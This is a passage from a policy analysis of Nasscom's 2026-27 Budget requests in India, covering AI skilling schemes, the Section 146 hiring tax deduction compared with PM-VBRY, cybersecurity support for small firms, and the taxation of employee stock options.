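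FutureSkills Prime already offers the basic courses that the AI services scheme might fund. It does not offer practice on a client's project under an experienced engineer, which is the more useful part of Nasscom's proposal. If learners finished the online course first, MeitY could pay firms only for the supervised work and avoid paying for the same lessons twice.

### Missed targets in other skills programmes

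The skills ministry's free AI courses have a much lower completion rate. The ministry launched four in July 2025 under its Skilling for AI Readiness programme. Of the 2.3 lakh people who enrolled, nearly 29,800 had received certificates when the minister reported to Parliament, according to TelecomLive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt's AI courses certified*. Ministry officials said such rates were normal for free online learning. People do sign up casually when a course is free, so a programme shouldn't be judged by its enrolment.

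The government's main scheme for short classroom courses, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), aimed to certify 30 lakh people in 2025-26 but certified 3.04 lakh, Careers360 reports. The number trained fell from 20.4 lakh to 1.5 lakh in one year. Training companies can't easily keep good teachers when the number of trainees changes that much.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined PMKVY's first three phases in a report that reached Parliament in December 2025. For more than 90% of participants, the bank-account field in the scheme's database was blank or held meaningless entries, which made it hard to check who had received the money due to trainees. IT firms have proper payroll records, so MeitY could avoid this failure by requiring those records with every claim, though they would not help it judge the quality of the training.

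### How NITI Aayog's roadmap compares with Nasscom's request

NITI Aayog's roadmap of February 2026 sets a goal of $750–850 billion in annual revenue for the technology sector by 2035, and estimates that the industry will fall $250–300 billion short on its current path. NITI Aayog and Nasscom agree on the direction of change, including the move towards reusable products and outcome-linked pricing, but disagree on who should pay for it.

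| Nasscom's request | NITI Aayog's recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Public support for developing and selling AI offerings | Firms should spend 1–2% of revenue on research and development |
| Courses tied to supervised project work | A national AI Talent Mission with short courses for specific roles, and funding tied to employment results |
| Shared facilities, specialists and joint projects for small firms | Trade missions, a common brand, and help with foreign certification and contracts |
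| Tax certainty for GCCs | A single online system for central, state and city approvals |
| Later taxation of employee stock options | Clearer rules on stock options |
| A larger tax deduction for hiring | None |
| Cybersecurity support for MSMEs | None. Cybersecurity appears as a market in which Indian firms can grow |

The roadmap's executive summary mentions targeted research support for software companies and other fast-growing technology firms, along with shared infrastructure. But the detailed recommendations to government contain no programme for either and focus on faster approvals, access to foreign markets and the workforce. Nasscom can fairly cite the roadmap for its account of the problem, but the roadmap gives little support to a general subsidy for product development.

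The research target of one to two per cent of revenue would amount to $1.5–3 billion a year, or roughly ₹14,000–29,000 crore, for the $149 billion IT services segment. A ₹1,000 crore scheme would cover 3–7% of one year's spending at that level, so it would make little difference if spread across the whole industry.

To explain why small firms struggle, Nasscom stresses a lack of finance, specialists and time for training, while NITI Aayog says that small providers lack a recognised name abroad and have trouble with foreign certification and procurement rules. NITI Aayog wants trade missions to Japan, the Middle East and Germany, with places for small firms, and cites South Korea's missions to German engineering clusters as a model.

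Both accounts are plausible, and they apply at different stages. A firm without a prototype needs money or engineers. Once its product works, the firm can still have no revenue if it fails a German bank's security review, however it paid for development. Help at that stage would be fairly cheap, and large exporters that already have certificates and sales offices would have little reason to claim it.

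NITI Aayog estimates, based on Nasscom's data, that retraining and redeployment could protect about 1.5 million technology jobs at risk from AI. It wants the government to work with industry bodies such as Nasscom to map which roles are disappearing and which are growing. A shared map could help small and mid-sized firms, which often have no organised way to redesign jobs, avoid expensive guesswork.

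In Budget 2026-27, Sitharaman announced a standing committee on "Education to Employment and Enterprise" to recommend measures for the services sector. Its remit includes assessing how AI and other new technologies affect jobs and skills. Its findings would help MeitY choose courses for the AI services scheme, because retraining a software tester for a role that AI will automate two years later wastes money and the tester's time.

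### What a services firm could apply for today

The proposal overlaps most with existing programmes in basic courses and computing, where the government would do better to improve what it already has. The clearest gap is in support for small, established firms that need to pay engineers while they build a first product or learn a new job. Most of these programmes don't cover large exporters either, but those companies can pay for such work themselves.

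The last column of the table covers a services firm with 40 engineers, founded in 2005, that wants to build an insurance-claims tool on an existing AI model.

| Programme | Who it serves | What it pays for | Could this firm apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndiaAI computing | Mainly AI start-ups and researchers | Part of the cost of GPU time | Possibly, but the tool needs little of it |
| IndiaAI model development | Developers of Indian foundation models | Building the models | No, because it is not training one |
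| IndiaAI start-up financing | AI and deep-tech start-ups | Risk capital | Normally not, because of its age |
| IndiaAI FutureSkills | University students | Student support and laboratories | No |
| Promotion of IT and ITeS Industries | Mostly technology start-ups | Incubation, mentoring and trade events | Perhaps for trade events |
| RDI fund | Companies doing advanced research | Long-term loans and equity | Only if a fund manager accepts the tool as research |
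| FutureSkills Prime | Individual learners | Online courses | Its engineers can enrol, but the firm gets nothing for their time |
| PMKVY | Mostly young people looking for work | Short vocational courses | No |
| AI services scheme (proposed) | Technology services firms | AI development, sales and retraining | Not yet: the scheme does not exist |

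## Job creation and the tax incentive for hiring

Nasscom presents its Budget requests partly as a way to create jobs, which can mean three things. A firm can move a software tester it already employs into a job checking AI agents. It can hire a graduate to replace someone who left. Or it can end the year with more employees than it had at the start. Retraining and replacement may be worthwhile, but neither increases the firm's total employment.

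The AI services scheme would mainly train existing staff for new roles, with some places for new entrants. Section 146, the hiring deduction that Nasscom wants to widen, applies only if a firm's total number of employees rises. A firm could therefore retrain half its engineers, as Nasscom hopes, and gain nothing from the deduction.

### What Section 146 allows

Employers already deduct wages from their taxable profit as a business expense. Section 146 lets them deduct a further 30% of the pay of additional employees, for three consecutive tax years beginning with the year they hire them. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of India reproduces the text in ICAI's *Deduction in respect of additional employee cost*. The main conditions are:

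- The employer must make a business profit and be large enough to need a tax audit. For a business that deals almost entirely through banks, that generally means turnover above ₹10 crore. A firm with 15 engineers billing $30 an hour earns about ₹7.8 crore, so it is too small.
- The recruit can earn no more than ₹25,000 a month, not counting the employer's compulsory provident-fund contributions.
- The recruit must belong to a recognised provident fund, a retirement savings scheme into which employer and employee both pay.
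- The recruit must work for at least 240 days in the tax year, or 150 days in clothing, footwear and leather manufacturing.
- The business cannot be one that the employer bought, or created by splitting up an existing business.

The 240-day rule can delay the deduction for IT firms. The tax year ends on 31 March, so a recruit normally has to start by 4 August to qualify in the same year, and many campus recruits start later. Those recruits count as additional employees of the next tax year if they work 240 days in it, so the employer can still claim the deduction for them.

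Parliament set the ceiling at ₹25,000 a month in 2016. The standard starting package at the largest IT exporters has long been around ₹3.5 lakh a year, or about ₹29,000 a month, so these jobs pay slightly too much to qualify. If the ceiling had risen by 5% a year, it would now be about ₹41,000, which would cover most mass campus hiring. Nasscom wants it raised to ₹1 lakh.

### Why total headcount has to rise

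An existing business gets no deduction unless it has more employees than it had on the last day of the previous tax year. The table shows how this rule affects a hypothetical firm that starts the year with 1,000 employees, assuming all its recruits meet the other conditions.

| What happens during the year | Employees at the end | Recruits who earn the deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm retrains 100 testers | 1,000 | 0 |
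| It hires 130 graduates and 130 people leave | 1,000 | 0 |
| It hires 130 graduates and 200 people leave | 930 | 0 |
| It hires 180 graduates and 130 people leave | 1,050 | 50 |

The figure of 50 in the last row comes from the most natural reading of the Act, which defines an additional employee as one whose employment increases the total number of employees. The Act does not specify which 50 of the 180 recruits count, and this matters if their salaries differ.

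A large firm has to hire many people before it benefits from the incentive. At its current attrition rate of 13.3%, TCS loses about 80,000 of its 598,000 employees a year and has to replace them all before any new hire counts as additional. By April it had made 25,000 offers to new graduates for FY27, with further hiring to depend on demand (Malik, 2026, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*). If TCS hired only those graduates, its workforce would shrink considerably, so its recent growth must also come from other recruits. Wipro, whose workforce fell by 6,716 in the September quarter, would gain nothing from a higher ceiling in a year when it shrank.

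The headcount test limits the cost of the incentive because firms cannot claim the deduction for merely replacing employees who leave. But the baseline resets every year. If a firm cuts its workforce from 1,000 to 900 in one year and rebuilds it to 950 in the next, it can claim for 50 additional employees despite being smaller than when it started. Section 146 also contains no clause withdrawing the deduction if a recruit leaves in the second year.

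### What the deduction is worth

A recruit earning ₹60,000 a month would qualify only under Nasscom's proposed ceiling. The main concessional tax rate for Indian companies is 22%, which rises to 25.168% with a 10% surcharge and a 4% cess, an extra levy for health and education (22% × 1.10 × 1.04). Budget 2026 proposed no change to this regime, according to the tax publisher Taxsutra, and TaxGuru confirms the 4% cess for the tax year that began in April 2026. Under the old Act, companies on this rate gave up most other deductions but kept the one for hiring.

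The calculation for one year is:

- Salary: ₹60,000 × 12 = ₹7.2 lakh
- Extra deduction: 30% × ₹7.2 lakh = ₹2.16 lakh
- Tax saved: 25.168% × ₹2.16 lakh = about ₹54,400

The saving is ₹54,400 a year, or 7.6% of the salary. Over three years it comes to about ₹1.63 lakh if the recruit's pay stays the same. The incentive is slightly stronger than 7.6% because the salary itself reduces the company's tax. After tax, the recruit costs about ₹5.39 lakh a year, and the saving is 10% of that. A recruit would therefore need to bring in about ₹6.5 lakh a year, instead of ₹7.2 lakh, to be worth hiring.

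The deduction could tip the decision when a manager is already close to hiring someone. It won't help much if the firm has no client work for the recruit, because the firm would still have to pay more than 90% of the salary. The deduction is also worth nothing in a year when the firm owes no tax, and the firm benefits only when it settles its tax, after paying the wages.

Most of the money would probably go to firms that were growing anyway. Suppose a firm planned to add 50 people and the deduction persuades it to add 55. The government gives up ₹1.63 lakh for each of the 55, or about ₹90 lakh in total, which is ₹18 lakh for each extra job. That is most of the ₹21.6 lakh a recruit earns in three years. If the firm added 60 people instead, the cost per extra job would fall to ₹9.8 lakh. Both hiring responses are invented, but they show how much the cost per extra job depends on how many hires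 the deduction causes.

### PM-VBRY

Nasscom took the ₹1 lakh figure from the government's main hiring subsidy, Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana (PM-VBRY). The scheme covers people who start a job in any industry between 1 August 2025 and 31 July 2027, and has an outlay of ₹99,446 crore up to 2031-32. It makes separate payments to workers and employers.

People who join the provident fund for the first time and earn no more than ₹1 lakh a month can receive one month's provident-fund wage, up to ₹15,000. They get the first instalment after six months in the job and the second after twelve months, once they have completed a financial literacy course.

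Employers receive a monthly amount for each additional employee who stays at least six months. The payments last two years, or four in manufacturing. The rates below come from the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana Guidelines* (2025).

| Wage on which the provident-fund contributions are based | Payment to the employer per month |
| --- | --- |
| Up to ₹10,000 | Up to ₹1,000 |
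| ₹10,001 to ₹20,000 | ₹2,000 |
| Above ₹20,000 | ₹3,000 |

The ₹1 lakh limit applies to gross pay, while the payment depends on the provident-fund wage, which can be much lower. If an employer contributes on only ₹15,000 of a ₹60,000 salary, it receives ₹2,000 a month instead of ₹3,000.

PM-VBRY also requires headcount to grow, but its baseline is harder to manipulate. For an established employer, the baseline is the average number of employees from August 2024 to July 2025. Firms with a baseline below 50 must add at least two people, and firms at 50 or above must add at least five. The firm that shrank from 1,000 to 900 and then grew to 950 would receive nothing if its baseline was 1,000.

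### Results of PM-VBRY so far

The official figures for first-time employees under PM-VBRY are hard to reconcile. PIB's *Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rojgar Yojana (PM-VBRY)* (2026), a government summary dated 1 August 2026, gives more than 72 lakh. Nine days later, the labour ministry told Parliament the figure was 99.9 lakh, according to Business Standard's *Women account for less than a third of PM-VBRY first-time employees* (2026). The two figures may use different dates or definitions.

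Neither figure is a count of new jobs. A first-time member of the provident fund may have replaced someone who retired or done the same job informally for years. In June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi nevertheless credited the scheme with nearly 70 lakh new jobs and an equal number of first-time workers, according to The Pioneer's *PM disburses Rs 2,400 cr under PM-VBRY; Noida hosts regional outreach event* (2026). PMIndia's official announcement of the same event, *PM to disburse incentives worth around ₹2,400 crore* (2026), put the number of jobs supported at 15 lakh.

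Payments are a better guide, because an employer must pass the headcount test to receive one. By June 2026 the government had paid ₹745 crore to 13.18 lakh workers and ₹2,069 crore to 67,369 establishments, according to Kashmir Life's report on a labour ministry reply to Parliament. These payments total 2.8% of the outlay. Spending has been slow partly because nobody qualifies for a payment until six months after starting work.

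In Jammu and Kashmir, employers had received ₹5.23 crore for 5,228 additional jobs, or about ₹10,000 a job. If the national average is similar, the ₹2,069 crore covers roughly 21 lakh additional jobs, against a target of about 2.59 crore jobs. These jobs are counted above a baseline, and employers would have added some of them without the subsidy.

More than 80% of the establishments that received payments had fewer than 25 workers, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi to disburse incentives worth 2,400 crore rupees under PM-VBRY* (2026). But the average payment was about ₹3.1 lakh per establishment, the amount due for 17 extra workers over six months at the top rate, so a minority of larger employers has probably received much of the money.

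### Should the two ceilings match?

Business Standard reports that Nasscom argues matching the ₹1 lakh limit "would extend the incentive to more formal jobs", including entry-level technology roles. Nasscom is right that the present ceiling excludes many ordinary graduate jobs. It also seems odd for one government incentive to cover a ₹60,000 job while another excludes it.

But the same ceiling would affect the two incentives differently. PM-VBRY pays a fixed amount, which shrinks as a share of pay as salaries rise, whereas the deduction is a percentage, so employers would save the most on their best-paid recruits.

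| Monthly pay | Tax saved per year under Section 146 with a ₹1 lakh ceiling | Maximum PM-VBRY payment per year, before tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ₹25,000 | ₹22,700 | ₹36,000 |
| ₹40,000 | ₹36,200 | ₹36,000 |
| ₹60,000 | ₹54,400 | ₹36,000 |
| ₹1 lakh | ₹90,600 | ₹36,000 |

An employer could also claim both the PM-VBRY payments and the tax incentive for the same recruit. The PM-VBRY guidelines expressly allow employers to receive the payments on top of other incentives, although the payments are taxable. For the recruit on ₹60,000, the employer would keep about ₹54,000 after tax of the ₹72,000 it receives over two years. Adding the ₹1.63 lakh in tax savings brings the total to about ₹2.17 lakh, or 10% of three years' salary. Employers can already combine the two for recruits earning ₹25,000 or less, and Nasscom's proposal would let them do so for much better-paid jobs.

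PM-VBRY will close to new recruits after July 2027 unless the government extends it. If the higher ceiling applied from April 2027, the overlap would then cover only people hired in those four months, plus some who joined late the year before. After July, Section 146 would match the limit of a closed scheme. The government could avoid most double payments by applying the higher ceiling only to people hired from August 2027, or by reducing the deduction by whatever the employer receives under PM-VBRY.

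Cost is a more serious objection. Section 146 is open to banks, hospitals and retailers as well as technology firms. For every 10 lakh additional employees on ₹60,000 a month, the government would forgo about ₹5,400 crore a year. The total would not be capped, as PM-VBRY's outlay is. A monthly pay ceiling of about ₹40,000 would cover most entry-level IT jobs at a much lower cost.

GCCs might benefit more than the IT services firms at the centre of Nasscom's other proposals. An expanding GCC easily passes the headcount test and pays many of its junior engineers between ₹25,000 and ₹1 lakh a month. If it hires these engineers from an exporter that then shrinks, the GCC gets the deduction even though the industry has gained no jobs.

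### Entry-level hiring in 2026

The five largest IT firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, but demand for their services remained weak, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Sangeetha G reports in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026) that the rating agency Crisil expects little net hiring in the sector this financial year or next.

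Hiring is weaker for beginners than for technology workers generally. Overall demand for technology work rose 10% in a year, while demand for entry-level IT roles eased, according to IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026). At the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges, recruiters are hiring fewer people for conventional software jobs and seeking more for specialised technology and engineering roles, according to Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026).

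Firms are willing to pay well for the skills they want. HCLTech offers new graduates with specialised skills up to ₹18 lakh a year while still recruiting large numbers on campuses, according to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026). The top offer works out to ₹1.5 lakh a month, which is above Nasscom's proposed ceiling. For other graduates, the main obstacles seem to be weak demand and the wrong skills, and a 10% saving on the cost of employing them does little to fix either.

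Preventing a later shortage of experienced workers is a better reason to subsidise beginners than matching two ceilings. Industry experts told CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) that India could face such a shortage if firms hire far fewer graduates now. The risk of poaching that discourages firms from running expensive AI courses also applies to training juniors. But Section 146 isn't designed for this problem, since it covers an experienced recruit on ₹90,000 a month as well as a new graduate, and gives nothing to a firm that replaces departing senior staff with juniors. A deduction limited to people in their first formal job would fit this argument better.

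### Do hiring subsidies work?

Hiring subsidies can raise employment. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, studied a cut in the payroll tax that Swedish employers paid for young workers, worth about 16% of pay by 2009. Youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, and firms with many young workers expanded, especially those short of credit. The Swedish cut was larger than the saving under Section 146 and covered existing young employees as well as new ones.

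In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019) found that a French subsidy for low-wage hiring by firms with fewer than ten employees raised employment during the 2009 recession. It worked well largely because it was temporary, employers had not expected it, and it could not easily push up wages for those jobs. According to their model, a permanent subsidy in a more flexible labour market would have cost much more per job created.

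Nasscom's proposal has few of those advantages. Section 146 has no end date, employers would know about a higher ceiling two months before the tax year began, and salaries between ₹25,000 and ₹1 lakh are well above any minimum wage. Engineers with scarce skills might receive some of the benefit as higher pay. The audit requirement also excludes very small firms, the group that responded in France.

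India has published many counts of the beneficiaries of hiring subsidies but little evidence of the subsidies' effects. An earlier subsidy, Aatmanirbhar Bharat Rojgar Yojana, reached 60.49 lakh people by March 2024, according to the Ministry of Labour and Employment's *Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rojgar Yojana (PMVBRY) promotes employment generation* (2025). That total does not show how many of them would have found work without the subsidy.

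PM-VBRY's guidelines provide for an outside evaluation after its first year, which ended in July 2026. If the evaluation compares subsidised employers with similar ones that just missed the threshold, the finance ministry could use the results to decide on Nasscom's request. The ministry could also check past tax and payroll records for an unusual number of recruits earning just under ₹25,000. Such a cluster would show that employers respond to the deduction, although some may simply have held pay down to qualify.

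## Cybersecurity support for small firms

Nasscom's cybersecurity request covers MSMEs in both manufacturing and services, so a foundry could apply as easily as a software firm. Business Standard reports that the money would come partly from the firms and partly from a capped initial allocation, and would strengthen basic protections and business continuity, meaning a firm's ability to keep working or restart quickly after an attack. Free Press Journal reports that the programme would help firms "establish and maintain" these protections, and maintaining them is the harder part for a firm with no security staff.

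The reports do not specify the cap, the firm's share of the cost or the body that would run the programme. Candidates include CERT-In, India's national cyber-incident agency, which has the technical knowledge; the MSME ministry, whose field offices already deal with small firms; and the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom set up. The choice matters because some of Nasscom's members sell security services and could receive much of the money.

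The programme would probably have to start from scratch. MeitY has a budget of ₹21,633 crore for 2026-27, but PRS Legislative Research lists no scheme for MSME security among the ministry's main schemes.

### How an attack on a supplier harms its customers

Nasscom made the request because small firms are increasingly part of global technology delivery networks, Prokerala reports. A criminal may be able to enter a customer's systems with a password stolen from a supplier. In 2013, attackers broke into the American retailer Target with a refrigeration contractor's login and took about 40 million payment card numbers.

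An attack can also stop deliveries. In 2022, Toyota shut all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day and lost production of about 13,000 vehicles after hackers attacked Kojima Industries, one of its plastic parts suppliers.

Suppose good protection costs a supplier ₹3 lakh a year, and reduces the supplier's own expected losses by ₹2 lakh and its customers' by ₹4 lakh. The protection is worth twice what it costs, but the supplier doesn't buy it because doing so would leave the supplier ₹1 lakh worse off.

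The argument for cybersecurity support differs from the one for subsidising AI offerings. An AI grant benefits the country only if the firm builds something useful, and officials have to guess which firms will. The basic precautions against cyberattacks are well known and protect customers whether or not the supplier is good at business.

Customers could pay for a small supplier's protection themselves. A carmaker that buys most of a supplier's output can write security requirements into the contract and pay a slightly higher price to cover them. This works less well for a supplier with twenty customers, because each would rather the others paid. Customers also can't easily check whether a supplier's backups work.

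A common standard with an independent check would ease both problems and cost the government much less than subsidising every firm's software. It would also help good suppliers win contracts, which gives them a reason to pay part of the cost.

### CERT-In's baseline

India already has a standard of this kind, though without a compulsory check. CERT-In's *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls for Micro, Small, and Medium Enterprises (MSMEs)* (2025) makes 45 recommendations across 15 areas of security. The table lists some of them, with invented examples from a small factory.

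| Area | Recommendation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | Keep an up-to-date inventory of hardware, software and information | The list includes the old computer that runs the cutting machine |
| Software updates | Install security fixes regularly and follow official warnings | Office computers update themselves overnight |
| Passwords | Require a second proof of identity for critical systems and remote access | The owner enters a code from a phone to log in from home |
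| Backups | Keep encrypted copies off site and offline, and test them | Someone unplugs a backup disk every Friday and takes it elsewhere |
| Access | Review accounts every quarter and whenever someone leaves | A buyer who resigns loses access to the customer's ordering system that day |
| Training | Teach all staff the basics at least twice a year | The accounts clerk learns to phone a supplier before changing its bank details |
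| Suppliers | Hold outside providers to at least the same baseline | The factory asks its payroll company about its security |

Some of CERT-In's recommendations suit larger companies better. It wants firms to separate administrative, financial and data duties, but in a small firm one person may do all three. It also recommends that passwords expire at set intervals, but British and American official guidance now discourages this because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. A small firm should probably start with the second proof of identity and the offline backup.

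### Is an audit compulsory?

CERT-In writes that MSMEs "may" have an approved company audit them against the baseline at least once a year. Deccan Chronicle's *15 Elemental Cyber Defense Controls to Secure MSMEs* correctly reports the annual audit as a recommendation.

Some security companies describe it differently. Zecurion's *New CERT-In Rules Mandate Annual Cybersecurity Audits for India’s MSME* presents the audit as compulsory. xIoTz's *CERT-In MSME Compliance Checklist* (2026) calls all 15 controls "enforceable legal obligations". Both companies would benefit if small firms believed this. CERT-In thanks an expert from xIoTz for helping with the document.

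Parts of the baseline repeat binding rules. CERT-In's 2022 directions require companies to report cyber incidents to the agency within six hours of noticing or hearing about them, and to keep system logs for 180 days. The rest could become compulsory in practice through contracts, since a firm that follows the baseline has to ask its suppliers to do the same.

India could not currently audit many small firms every year. CERT-In had approved 231 audit organisations, according to *CERT-In handled over 29.44 lakh cyber incidents in 2025, gains global recognition* (The Morung Express). More than 7.3 crore businesses had registered as MSMEs by the end of 2025, Aviation & Defence Universe reports from an official review. Most are tiny and need no audit, but if 1% asked for one each year, each audit organisation would have to do nearly 3,200 a year, or about 13 every working day.

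It is unclear whether Nasscom wants to tie its programme to CERT-In's baseline. The quoted parts of the submission don't mention it, though Business Today tagged its 3 December report with both "CERT-In cybersecurity controls" and "MSME cybersecurity scheme". Using the existing baseline would be sensible, because a second official standard would give small firms two checklists to follow.

### Official data on attacks

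Nobody seems to have a reliable count of cyberattacks on Indian MSMEs. In December 2023 the MSME ministry told Parliament that it had no data on these attacks or on the businesses that had closed because of them, according to KNN India's *Data Gap On Cyberattacks Impacting Business Closures* (2023).

CERT-In handled more than 29.44 lakh incidents in 2025, according to PIB, but that figure covers organisations of every size, and it mixes minor events with serious ones. Narrower official figures exist for some groups:

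| Group | Period | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private-sector organisations | 2022 | 11.99 lakh |
| Private-sector organisations | 2023 | 13.88 lakh |
| Private-sector organisations | 2024 | 7.32 lakh |
| Banking and healthcare | 2025 | 6.05 lakh |
| Banking and healthcare | First half of 2026 | 3.67 lakh |

Incidents in banking and healthcare were running about 22% above the 2025 rate in early 2026, based on figures from Outlook Money. The private-sector count, from NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*, fell by almost half in 2024, but the number of attacks is unlikely to have fallen that much. Firms may have reported fewer incidents, or officials may have counted them differently.

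Vendors' figures are more dramatic. In July 2024 a member of Parliament asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology about a security company's claim that attacks on start-ups and MSMEs had risen by 500%. The reply opened with a list of protective measures. Business Today's *Report on losses incurred by SMBs due to cyber-attacks not verified* (2022) says the government distrusted a similar report two years earlier because such findings generally come from the company's own products or customers and the underlying data are not available.

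The case for the programme relies on how attacks spread and on foreign evidence, because the number of small Indian firms attacked is unknown. MeitY could start to fill this gap cheaply by adding a question about the victim's size to CERT-In's incident form.

### AI and the number of software flaws

AI tools increased the number of software flaws discovered in 2026. These discoveries improve security if the software maker issues a fix and users install it before criminals exploit the flaw. Each published flaw gives criminals another way to attack a firm that never updates its software.

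The government is also worried about the speed of attacks. In July the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that AI could enable "rapid vulnerability exploitation" and convincing fraud in many languages, according to the news agency ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). The government has also issued guidelines asking equipment makers to build protection into their products.

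A small firm could not have kept up with the official warnings even before this year's increase. CERT-In published 1,530 alerts and 390 vulnerability notes in 2025, nearly eight for every working day. Most concern products that a given small firm doesn't own, but someone has to know what the firm owns and decide which warnings apply. Automatic updates remove much of this work for ordinary office software. They don't help with a machine tool whose controller runs on a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. The best protection for such a machine is usually to keep it off the internet and the office network.

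CERT-In already offers free help, though few organisations use it. It recommends that MSMEs join its malware-warning centre, Cyber Swachhta Kendra, but The Morung Express reports that only 1,427 organisations have joined. It also recommends that firms take part in its exercises, and ANI reports 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. A new programme could have the same low uptake if it waits for small firms to apply.

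### Evidence from Britain's Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. A firm answers a questionnaire, which an outside assessor checks, and pays a few hundred pounds. A more expensive version includes technical tests. The government requires the certificate for some public contracts.

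The best-known result is from the government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme, which reported that organisations with the controls in place made 92% fewer insurance claims.

That figure almost certainly overstates the certificate's effect, because careful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year. If all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified firms will make 90% fewer claims than uncertified firms even if certification changes nothing.

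Such and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, avoided this problem by testing the controls instead of comparing firms. They assessed how 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet would affect small firms' networks with and without the five controls. The controls blocked or reduced the threat from nearly all the flaws. This is good evidence that the controls work when a firm applies them properly, but it doesn't show how many firms keep applying them after they get the certificate.

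In the UK government's 2024 survey, only about 3% of businesses said they followed the Cyber Essentials scheme, ten years after its launch. The UK and Singapore have both concluded that small firms need expert help as well as a list of controls. In 2023 the UK began offering some small organisations in high-risk fields around 20 hours of free expert help to put the controls in place. Singapore pays up to 70% of the cost of a consultant who acts as a small firm's part-time head of security.

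Nasscom's cap gives India a chance to learn more than Britain has about whether such support works. If eligible applications exceed the budget, MeitY could choose among them by lottery and test the security of the firms that were and weren't selected a year later. The two groups would be equally careful on average, so a difference would show the programme's effect. Counting reported incidents would be a poor substitute for testing, because a firm with better monitoring notices more attacks.

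### A parts maker with 30 employees

A small company near Pune might make metal brackets for a carmaker and have 15 computers, an accounts server, an old machine controller and a login to the carmaker's ordering system. The production manager's nephew might look after the computers in his spare time.

CERT-In's document gives no costs, and prices vary widely, so the figures below are assumptions. They still help compare the options the government might fund.

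| Item | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| Security software, firewall and backups | ₹1.2 lakh |
| Two hours a week from a specialist shared with 19 other firms | ₹60,000 |
| An outside test of the firm's systems | ₹60,000 |
| Total | ₹2.4 lakh |

The parts maker earns ₹30 lakh a year, a 5% margin on sales of ₹6 crore. It can afford security tools, but it could not justify paying the specialist's total cost of ₹12 lakh a year alone to have someone run them. By a rough count, nearly half of CERT-In's 45 recommendations require work that someone has to repeat indefinitely.

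With ₹60,000, the government could pay either half the cost of the tools or the company's whole share of the cost of the specialist. Subsidising the tools would give the company a discount on software it could have bought anyway, and nobody would read the alerts. If the government paid for the specialist instead, someone would check the updates, close old accounts and test whether the backups can be restored. The company would buy the tools itself, so it would still contribute two-thirds of the ₹1.8 lakh spent on both.

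Two hours a week does not cover nights and weekends, however. If a clerk opens an infected invoice on Saturday afternoon, the malware may have encrypted the firm's drawings and accounts by Sunday. Keeping one person on watch at all hours takes about five staff. At ₹8 lakh each, they cost ₹40 lakh a year, or ₹20,000 per firm if 200 firms share them. A local industry association could organise this more easily than 200 firms applying separately.

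Business continuity depends on inexpensive preparations. A small firm that makes brackets for a carmaker needs an offline copy of its drawings and machine settings, a printed list of people to call, and an agreement with another workshop that could take urgent orders. It also needs to practise restoring its files. If restoration takes two days and the carmaker holds three days' stock of brackets, the assembly line keeps running.

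The cap would force the government to choose among firms. At ₹1.2 lakh per firm, half the cost of the full package, a hypothetical ₹100 crore would support about 8,300 firms for one year, or roughly one in 9,000 registered MSMEs. Allocating support on a first-come, first-served basis would favour firms that already follow cybersecurity news. The case for public funding is strongest for suppliers that can log in to customers' systems or are the only source of an important part. Large customers could help identify these suppliers.

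Protection also lapses if the funding ends. The government could pay a larger share in the first year and less in the second and third, so that the bracket maker gradually takes over the specialist's fee. If the bracket maker won't pay ₹60,000 by then, the carmaker has a good reason to pay it instead.

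## Taxing employee stock options later

Nasscom also wants employees of unlisted companies to pay tax later on shares they get through employee stock option plans (ESOPs), which give staff the right to buy shares in their company at a set price. These employees can owe lakhs of rupees in tax before they can sell any shares to pay it.

### From grant to sale

Suppose a start-up *grants* an engineer an option to buy 1,000 shares at ₹10 each. The engineer cannot use the option until it *vests*, typically after some years in the job. To *exercise* it, the engineer pays ₹10,000 and the company allots the shares. The engineer may not *sell* them until years later, if at all.

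Employees do not normally owe tax when stock options are granted or vest, but they do on exercising them, according to *ESOP Taxation in India*, a guide by the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. India taxes the discount as a perquisite, a benefit from an employer that is treated as salary. The Income Tax Department's *Perquisite* (2025) explains that, under Section 17 of the new Act, the taxable amount is the market value on the day of exercise minus what the employee pays.

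An unlisted share has no market price, so a merchant banker, a type of licensed financial adviser, has to estimate one. The estimate can be up to 180 days old, according to the Income Tax Department's *Taxation of Employee Stock Option Plan (ESOP)*. If the start-up has lost its biggest customer since then, an employee may pay tax on more than the shares are now worth.

An employee who later sells the shares pays capital gains tax on any rise in value since exercise. For unlisted shares, the rate is 12.5% if they were held for more than 24 months and the ordinary income-tax rate otherwise, according to Outlook Business' *Why Budget 2026 is Critical Moment for India’s ESOP Framework?*. The article calls this "dual taxation", which is a little misleading because the two taxes fall on different parts of the gain. The value at exercise is treated as the cost of the shares when capital gains tax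 is calculated.

### Restricted stock units

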